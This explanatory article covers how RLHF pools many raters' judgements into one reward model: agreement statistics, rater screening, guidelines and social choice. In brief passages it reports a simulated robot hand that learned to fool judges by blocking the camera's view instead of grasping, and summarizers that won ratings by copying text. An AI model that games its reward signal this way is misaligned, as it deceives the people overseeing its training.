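# Disagreement among human raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what shared guidelines do about it

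## How many people's ratings become one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters, most of them paid contractors, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response raters prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The method suits tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to define. For example, most people can choose the clearer of two explanations or the more tactful of two refusals, even though nobody has a formula for writing one.

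Raters do not always choose the same response. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in three well-known projects, raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of judgements. The reward model still gives each response a single score.

The method began with a single judge, and the formula that turns judges' choices into scores stayed the same as their number grew. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using a person's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and its mathematics has one "human overseer". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts,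 with hired raters and 64,832 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.

### From a choice to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model trained to predict text in a large corpus. Developers usually fine-tune it first on example responses that people have written, so that it follows instructions reasonably well. They then collect raters' choices between responses.

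Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater picks the second. Training uses the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it, which might have been the correct name, the fuller answer or the note of caution. A rater who finds such cautions tiresome would probably have made the same choice, and would choose differently from the first rater only on a pair where both responses have the name right.

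For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. To save money, they had only one rater judge most of the comparisons, so nobody knows whether a second rater would have agreed with those judgments.

Commercial practice has since become more elaborate. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers agree on detailed instructions with a data vendor and receive the ratings in weekly batches. Raters often use a scale of five or eight points, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and an even number of points rules out ties. In the projects he describes, training still reduces the answer to a choice of A or B, which discards how strongly the rater felt. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026,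 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the mix of human and AI judgements in the latest models is not publicly known.

Next comes the reward model. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer (the part that predicts the next word) and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. The network reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

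P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, the probability rises to 73%. It is 88% with a two-point lead and 98% with a four-point lead. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

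Training adjusts the network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave it. If that probability was 88%, the penalty is about 0.13; if it was 12%, the penalty is about 2.1. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the responses their raters had written averaged zero.

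The reward model r depends on the prompt and the response but not on who did the rating, so fitting it treats the choices of 40 contractors as evidence about one quantity. Suppose seven out of ten ratings favour response A over response B. The best-fitting difference between their rewards is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. That difference is the same whether ten people with firm views split seven to three or one person wavered over ten sittings and chose A in seven.

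In the last step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model they started with:

total reward = r(response) − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

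The constant β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model was useful. On other text, a high score may not reflect anything a rater approved. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that their analysis of pooled ratings extends to DPO, so this method does not avoid the difficulty with many raters.

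### What pooling assumes

Pooled data are ratings from many people put together without a record of who gave which. The assumption behind pooling becomes visible once each rater has a separate function. Write r_i for the reward function of rater i, meaning the scores that would explain that rater's choices if he or she judged consistently. Dong and colleagues then give each rater a separate Bradley–Terry probability, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does the same for each type of person:

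P_i(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i(A) − r_i(B))))

If n raters are equally likely to receive any pair, the pooled data reflect the average of these probabilities, (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n)/n. Training fits one reward function r to that average.

If every r_i is the same function, apart from a constant, the average probability equals each rater's own, and enough ratings will recover the shared scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this assumption as the common abstraction in the field, with preference treated as fixed and disagreement as noise around it.

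If the raters' reward functions differ, the average can hide their disagreement. Suppose one rater scores response A two points above response B, and another scores B two points above A. They choose A 88% and 12% of the time, so the average is 50% and the fitted gap between the responses is zero. Two raters who were indifferent between A and B would produce the same result. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models for differences between raters, points out more generally that a pooled fit describes an average rater who may not match any actual rater.

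The formula that fits each rater may also fail to fit their average. For example, a medical question might get three responses: A is short and accurate, B is long and accurate, and C is long and wrong. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and scores them 3, 0 and 0. Rater 2 cares only about accuracy and scores them 3, 3 and 0.

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 95% | 50% | 73% |
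| B preferred to C | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| A preferred to C | 95% | 95% | 95% |

To match the first two pooled figures, a single r needs a gap of 0.98 between A and B and another 0.98 between B and C. That puts A 1.95 points above C, for which the formula gives 88%, but the raters' figure is 95%. No set of three scores fits all three rows, so the trained model's scores can only approximate them. Dong and colleagues give the exact condition for a single r to fit, which is that the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero, and likewise for any other three responses. When they do not, the fit still returns a ranking. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier result that this ranking is the same as that of the Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others on average.

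A developer who has only pooled pairwise choices cannot work out what the different raters wanted. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, reports a proof that when raters differ, no finite number of pairwise choices can identify the mix of preferences behind them. Identifying that mix requires rankings of at least three responses. The InstructGPT raters supplied such rankings, but the reward model was trained on the pairs within each ranking.

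All of this assumes that r_i exists. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this as the first of three assumptions in the standard pipeline: that each rater has a preference about the response, that the rating task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Replacing r with r_i relaxes only the third assumption, and a rating can still have causes other than a settled preference.

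### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to calculate the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement (give or take 1.5 points) among the raters who produced their training data. Stiennon and colleagues found in their summarization project that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

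These figures flatter the raters, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that could have been above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each choose A half the time and agree on 73% of pairs. By chance they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so these raters are a little under halfway between the two.

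On another task, the same 73% agreement can be much closer to chance. If two raters are flagging harmful responses and each mark 80% of them as harmless, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.16. Raw agreement rates from different tasks are therefore a poor basis for comparison unless the source also reports how often raters gave each answer.

Neither number shows which pairs the raters disagreed on. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares two pairs of summaries from the Stiennon data. Raters split 11 to 11 on the first pair and were unanimous on the second. Two raters drawn at random from the 22 who rated the first pair would agree about 48% of the time. A dataset split evenly between these two kinds of pair would show average agreement of about 74%, close to the InstructGPT figure, but so would a dataset in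 which every pair was mildly contentious. A developer with only one rating per pair cannot tell which of these datasets they have.

### Guidelines and model specifications

Raters' choices depend partly on guidelines, the written instructions on which qualities to reward and how to weigh them. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instructed raters to favor responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The more helpful response was still to win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. During the collection of training data, they had instructed raters to put helpfulness first. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could therefore judge the same pair of responses in opposite ways, without any change in personal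 taste.

A model specification is a broader document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) names researchers and the "AI trainers" who work on RLHF as the intended readers, and the company promised to explore how far models could learn from the document directly. The current version contains hard rules that no user can override, defaults that users can change, rubrics for grey areas and short worked examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the primary audience, including employees, users and policymakers, though the company also trains and evaluates models against the text. A specification can also guide a model grader, a language model that judges responses in place of a human rater. A specification is supposed to hold for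 every rating job, while guidelines tell a rater how to do one, and the two can diverge if the developer revises only one of them.

A developer can defend using a single r by giving raters shared instructions. If raters apply the same rules, their private tastes matter less, and r can stand for what the rules require. How well this defence works depends on when a developer can treat many raters as one, how much training and written guidelines change raters' judgements, and how any remaining disagreement affects the reward that the model learns.

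## The view that raters share one reward function, up to error

The simplest defence of fitting one reward model to many people's ratings is that researchers pay raters to judge responses as the researchers themselves would. The researchers know roughly how they want a model to behave, but they cannot read tens of thousands of pairs of responses. A rater is therefore like an examiner who follows a marking scheme. The examiner may have private views about what makes a good essay, but a mark that departs from the scheme is an error, and the exam board corrects it.

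Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role "extension" because raters extend the designers' judgements to new cases. He distinguishes it from roles in which raters supply independent evidence or hold authority of their own. He argues that designers who use raters in this way have no reason not to overrule a rater they think got a case wrong. Disagreement between raters is then statistical noise around a fairly uniform target.

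This defence requires only that raters can do the same job, not that they have the same values. In one early task, raters had to choose the most positive and happy continuation of a passage from a book, and a rater who likes gloomy fiction can do that as well as anyone. On this view, the reward function r_i that each rater applies at work equals the developer's r, and any departure from r in a rater's choices is error.

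### Three early pipelines

The happy-continuation task comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages in a chosen style and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters saw four candidate texts and picked the best. Their instructions were a few lines long. For Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that was not in the post. About 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged themselves helped to convey what the instructions left out.

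The researchers left recruitment and most quality control to Scale AI, a data company. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and collected items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into the work of a larger group of freelancers and filtered out those who did badly on them. Scale therefore selected freelancers for their agreement with the trusted raters, and only sometimes checked quality against the researchers' own labels.

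Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, did much more of this work themselves. They defined the task as producing summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Before drafting instructions for a larger group, they judged many pairs and discussed their disagreements with a few early raters. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who met a minimum threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices.

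After selection, raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher by video call. Between 10% and 20% of the questions assigned to each rater came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they differed. The researchers also fired the lowest performers. To check whether raters' standards were drifting, they repeated one type of comparison in most batches and found little change.

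For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues faced a wider range of prompts, some of them sensitive, and screened candidate raters in four ways. They measured how often candidates agreed with them on which text to flag as sensitive, and on how to rank responses by quality. They graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge for sensitive speech. They used soft cut-offs of about 75% agreement for flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The final choice was subjective because the last criterion was subjective.

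The researchers expanded and revised the instructions during the project. In one excerpt, they remind raters that "the president" does not necessarily mean the president of the United States. For borderline cases, they suggest that raters ask themselves which response they would prefer to receive from a customer assistant, and they end by telling raters to use their best judgement. As in the summarization project, the researchers trained new raters and answered questions in a chat room. All 19 raters who replied to a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do.

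Ouyang and colleagues draw the conclusion themselves, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. But they also list the preferences of the raters and of the OpenAI customers whose prompts went into the training data. Coyne reads all three projects as cases of extension, but he notes that the InstructGPT team departed from it when they asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that would offend particular groups. That question would be irrelevant if the team were testing only for conformity.

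The table gives the agreement rates from the three projects.

| Project and task | Two raters | Rater and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations, best of four | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries, best of four | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries, better of two | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, general prompts, ranking | 73% | soft cut-off of 75% at selection | – |

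The text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between researchers and raters, but its table gives them as the rates between pairs of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats the version in the text. The figures above follow the table, which is probably more reliable because it lists each pairing separately with a margin of error.

Chance agreement is 25% for a choice among four texts and 50% for a choice between two, so kappa allows a fairer comparison than the raw rates. For Reddit summaries, kappa between two researchers was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, while kappa between a rater and a researcher rose from 0.17 to 0.54. This rise is consistent with raters learning to apply the developer's judgement. But the second project changed the selection, the training, the contact and the summaries all at once, and only experiments that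 vary one of these at a time could show which mattered.

### Which researcher is right?

The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which matters if a mistake is defined as a departure from their judgement. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, agreement was about 95%.

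The 95% figure is the best evidence in these papers for the shared-function view. It suggests that most of the researchers' initial disagreements came from haste, misreading or a point one of them had missed. If so, the developer's r can represent what its researchers would conclude after discussing a case. But discussion can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague, so the figure may overstate how much the researchers came to agree about the pairs.

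Some pairs of summaries show how much of this judgement the guidelines leave to raters. In one Reddit post, a bride-to-be, whose mother had left her, worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary reported doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. The other mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers considered the first inaccurate because the writer never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They considered the second accurate but too narrow to convey the post.

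The guidelines listed six qualities in rough order of weight, with essence first and accuracy third, but told raters that there were no strict rules for trading them off. Raters were to learn how to do this through practice and feedback. If raters do share one reward function, either the four or the three made a mistake here, but only the researchers could tell them which.

### What random mistakes do to the labels

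Raters do not have to be very accurate for the method to work. Suppose that a careful rater would choose response A over response B with probability p, and that a slip reverses each label with probability e, independently of everything else. The recorded label favours A if the careful choice was A and no slip occurred, or if the careful choice was B and a slip reversed it:

recorded probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

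With p = 0.90 and one label in five wrong (e = 0.20), this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The log odds, and with them the fitted gap in score, fall from 2.20 to 1.05, which still puts A clearly ahead.

The same formula can be written as

recorded probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

When e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so slips shrink A's lead without reversing it. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the lead reverses. The next table shows the effect on pairs of different closeness when e = 0.20.

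| Careful choice of A | Recorded choice of A | True gap in score | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Large gaps shrink more than small ones. However much better A is, its recorded share cannot exceed 80%, so its recorded lead cannot exceed 1.39 points. In the reinforcement learning step, smaller score gaps give more relative weight to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer can lower the penalty to compensate, but no single setting restores all the gaps, and training will discourage the worst responses too weakly.

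Because the shrinkage is uneven, the recorded choices also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, even if every rater has the same r. But random slips don't change the fitted ranking when developers compare all pairs equally often. The ranking then follows the Borda count, which orders responses by their average win rate, and slips pull all these averages towards one half by the same factor. A developer who knows e can also recover p from the recorded rate. With e = 0.20 and a recorded rate of 0.74, p = (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.90.

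Slips increase the number of labels a developer needs. For close pairs, a slip rate of e multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at e = 0.20 and 25 at e = 0.40.

Two findings from Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project fit this view. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others did not help the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. This makes sense if poor labels are mostly noisy versions of good ones.

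The second finding allows a rough numerical check of this view. Researchers agreed with individual raters 72% of the time, and with the majority choice of three raters 77% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that raters and researchers miss it independently with the same probability. Two people then agree 72% of the time if each is wrong on about 17% of pairs. A majority of three raters would be wrong on about 7.5% and would agree with a single researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%.

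The match is some evidence that raters share one reward function, but it is not conclusive. The calculation would give the same result if 17% of people, and the same share of researchers, sincerely preferred the other summary in each pair.

### Mistakes that raters share

The calculation holds only if errors are independent of each other and unrelated to what the responses contain. Ziegler and colleagues reported an early case where this condition failed. Their summarization models, which they called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers concluded that raters were not evaluating the quality the model was meant to learn.

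The researchers suspected that raters were taking a shortcut by looking mainly for copied sentences. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they judged 26 of the copying model's summaries accurate, against 8 from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. A rater using the shortcut could therefore work quickly and still be right about accuracy most of the time, but their judgements of overall quality would consistently err in favor of copied text.

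The direction of the errors matters. Suppose careful raters prefer a good paraphrase to a copied summary 75% of the time, but 40% of raters take the shortcut of always choosing the copy. The paraphrase then wins only 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the copy higher. If slips had instead reversed 40% of labels at random, the paraphrase would still have won 55%. Collecting more ratings does not help, since it only measures the 45% more precisely. Taking the majority vote of three raters lowers the paraphrase's share to 43%.

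The 2019 agreement rates may show the same problem. If raters make independent mistakes and researchers make fewer, a rater should agree with a researcher more often than with another rater. For example, if raters choose between two options and err 20% of the time, a rater picks the right answer 80% of the time but agrees with another rater only 68% of the time. On happy continuations, raters did agree more with researchers (44%) than with other raters (38%). On Reddit summaries, they agreed less with researchers (38%) than with other raters (46%), as would happen if raters shared a habit that the researchers lacked. This reversal is somewhat uncertain, because the margin of error is five points for agreement with researchers and two for agreement between raters.

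Casper and colleagues list further causes of shared errors among raters, including misconceptions, cognitive biases and pay per example, which gives raters a reason to cut corners. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from flat images. The hand learned to move between them and the object, which they could not distinguish from grasping in the images. Raters judging such images could all agree and still be wrong. In another experiment they cite, people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

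A developer can catch some shared errors by testing raters on items that researchers have judged with more care or better information, but not the errors that the researchers share. Ziegler and colleagues also doubted that averaging more labels would be enough when the task was ambiguous, since even honest raters, themselves included, struggled to weigh one defect against another consistently. They proposed asking raters to describe a problem or suggest a correction instead, because two people who disagree about the worst fault in a summary may still accept that the other has found a real one.

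### Does screening manufacture agreement?

Selecting raters by agreement became normal practice. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers pick high-agreement raters as "super raters". Casper and colleagues object that InstructGPT's selection procedure suggests a clear selection effect. If a developer turns away people who disagree, the remaining raters will agree even if people in general don't, so their agreement is poor evidence that people share a reward function.

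Someone who holds the shared-function view can accept all of this and reply that the screening worked as intended. Similarly, an exam board that drops examiners for ignoring the marking scheme is trying to get the scheme applied, not to survey their opinions. Coyne accepts that if raters merely extend the designers' judgement, worries about how well they represent the public are misplaced, and one would even expect the pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers. On this view, though, agreement among screened raters shows how reliably they apply the developer's judgement, so a developer cannot cite it as evidence of what people want.

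Screening seems to have done little to raise agreement among InstructGPT's raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The comparison is rough, since the groups may have judged different pairs.

The team also divided the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the held-out group, and 72.4% of those made by raters in the training groups. The gap of under three points suggests that the raters had much in common. But everyone in this test had passed the screening, and even the unscreened raters came from the same two vendors, so neither result is strong evidence about people outside that labour market.

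Screening by agreement is also crude. A candidate who would agree with the researchers on 80% of pairs in the long run has almost a one in five chance of scoring below 75% on a test of 50 pairs. The score also does not distinguish a careless candidate from one who reads every response closely but rejects the researchers' priorities. Both are unsuitable for a developer who wants its own judgement applied, but the careless candidate adds noise that more data can average out, while the other would pull the learned reward in a consistent direction.

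The reply to the objection therefore holds only to the extent that the developer is entitled to set the standard. This is easy to grant for summaries of Reddit posts. But Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people may disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they wrote, developers should involve the groups that the technology affects in defining good behaviour and hire raters from among them.

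## The view that raters have reward functions of their own

When people can reasonably disagree about how a model should behave, a rater who disagrees with the majority has not necessarily made a mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular reply about taking time to heal. Neither more care nor more discussion would show that one group had misjudged the replies.

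On this view, each rater has a separate reward function r_i, and the pooled data do not come from a single r. Training a model on those data can heavily favour one group. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the secular reply. The fitted reward gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. With a penalty β for moving away from the starting model, the optimal model multiplies the starting odds of the secular reply by exp(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often, the trained model would give the secular one 98% of the time.

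This would be a good result if the other 40% of raters had chosen by mistake, but if they meant their choices, the model now produces the response the majority prefers in nearly every conversation. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to the standard method for this reason, arguing that fitting a model to the average preference treats meaningful differences between people as noise.

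### Leaving "helpful" and "harmless" to the raters

The summarization and InstructGPT teams wrote down what raters should reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, an AI developer, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they were testing training techniques and did not aim to define either word. They did tell raters that "lying isn't helpful". Raters chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

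The researchers also didn't drop raters for disagreeing with them. They expected people who wrote well and held interesting conversations to judge responses well too, and they found writing easier to spot-check than choices. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering. But when they reviewed their most prolific raters, about 20 people accounted for some 80% of the data.

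The researchers agreed with raters on only 63% of about 320 comparisons, which they called poor compared with the earlier projects. Assuming both sides chose each response about half the time, kappa was 0.26, roughly half the figure for raters and researchers in the summarization project. Low agreement is expected if raters have their own ideas of helpfulness, but some of the disagreement was plainly error. For example, raters often preferred responses with broken web links.

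The largest reward model, which learned from the raters' pooled choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Pooling therefore seems to have cancelled out some of the differences between raters, whether these were mistakes or real preferences.

Bai and colleagues also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Reward models trained mainly on choices about one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Two raters who agree on what both words mean could therefore still prefer opposite responses, if one cares more about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Raters did not have to weigh the two, because they judged only one in each conversation. The researchers weighed them when they decided in what proportion to mix the two kinds of data.

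### People, places and topics in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, aimed to record disagreement. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific, and gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good. Most held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, up to four language models from a set of 21 answered the opening message, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

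In a survey beforehand, most raters agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They differed much more about the importance of value alignment, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Raters may share part of their reward functions and differ on the rest.

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by how often their answers beat those of other models. The ranking changed with the topic and with the rater's location. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial matters but not in the free conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among raters in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Chance probably explains some of these changes, since random samples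 of 100 raters were too noisy to separate the ten best models clearly.

Different groups also asked about different things, which makes their scores hard to compare. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. The researchers therefore looked for clusters of near-identical prompts. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. Raters' preferences still differed when they had asked nearly the same question.

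Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by simulating a small group choosing one model for everybody. Larger groups generally chose models that suited the population better, and groups of American men chose worse for the US population than representative groups did. Groups of 100 white raters did at least as well as representative groups for the population on average, but the models they chose suited non-white raters less well, which the average alone would not show.

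Even the best model for the US sample had only a 45% chance of receiving a rater's top score in an opening turn, where raters normally scored answers from four models. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The 45% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because even if all raters had the same reward function, the best model would sometimes give a worse answer than another model. The disagreements over near-identical prompts are better evidence, although those raters might also have seen different answers.

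### Larger and newer studies

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this problem by showing people the same responses. YouGov, a polling company, recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was a default response from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to differ in the values they expressed. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts familiar from international surveys, either secular against traditional values or self-expression against an emphasis on economic and physical security.

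In all five countries, the average choices clustered around the balanced response, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Part of this spread is due to chance. If the prompts were split equally between the two contrasts, each person answered about seven prompts for each. Someone picking at random among the three selected responses would have a one in four chance of scoring below 0.3 or above 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also chose these responses to bring out differences in values, so the survey does not measure how often ordinary pairs of responses divide people.

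Ordinary pairs of responses probably hide such differences. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses from language models in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one that stressed security. Raters who would have preferred such a response usually couldn't choose it, so the data didn't record their preference. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see where raters disagree.

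Other studies have looked at which groups of raters differ. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that model rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people chose between an original response and one altered to reduce risks, and picked the altered one 66.8% of the time. Those working outside the United States were 20% less likely to pick it than those working there, and native speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers.

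In the same study, people who had never done rating work were 30% less likely to choose the altered response, so some differences between raters may come from learning to do the job.

Dividing raters into groups does not remove the disagreement. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. A separate reward model for each country would therefore still average over people who want different things.

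PRISM and the five-country survey are good evidence that people have different preferences, but not that they would apply a developer's rules differently, because neither told people what to reward. Developers also publish little that would let outsiders check how far these findings apply to their own raters. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers have almost stopped describing raters' backgrounds and training since 2022.

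### Combining feedback as a problem of social choice

If raters have different reward functions, a developer who fits one reward model combines them by some rule, even if nobody chose the rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose it deliberately. They propose drawing on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. One of their examples has 23 voters and three options, which could just as well be 23 raters and three responses:

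| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three established voting rules pick three different winners. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The Borda count, whose ranking the pooled reward model matches when all pairs are compared equally often, puts C first with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20, even though 13 of the 23 raters prefer B to C.

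Among the 23 raters, most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, which can happen even when no rater is confused or careless. A rule called ranked pairs breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest majority, A over B, which makes B the winner.

Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that no better rule can remove the difficulty entirely. It applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If such a rule ranks A above B whenever everyone does, and compares A with B using only how people rank those two, it must follow one person's ranking regardless of everyone else's. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should relax the last condition and let other options affect the comparison. Many reasonable rules then become available, each with different faults.

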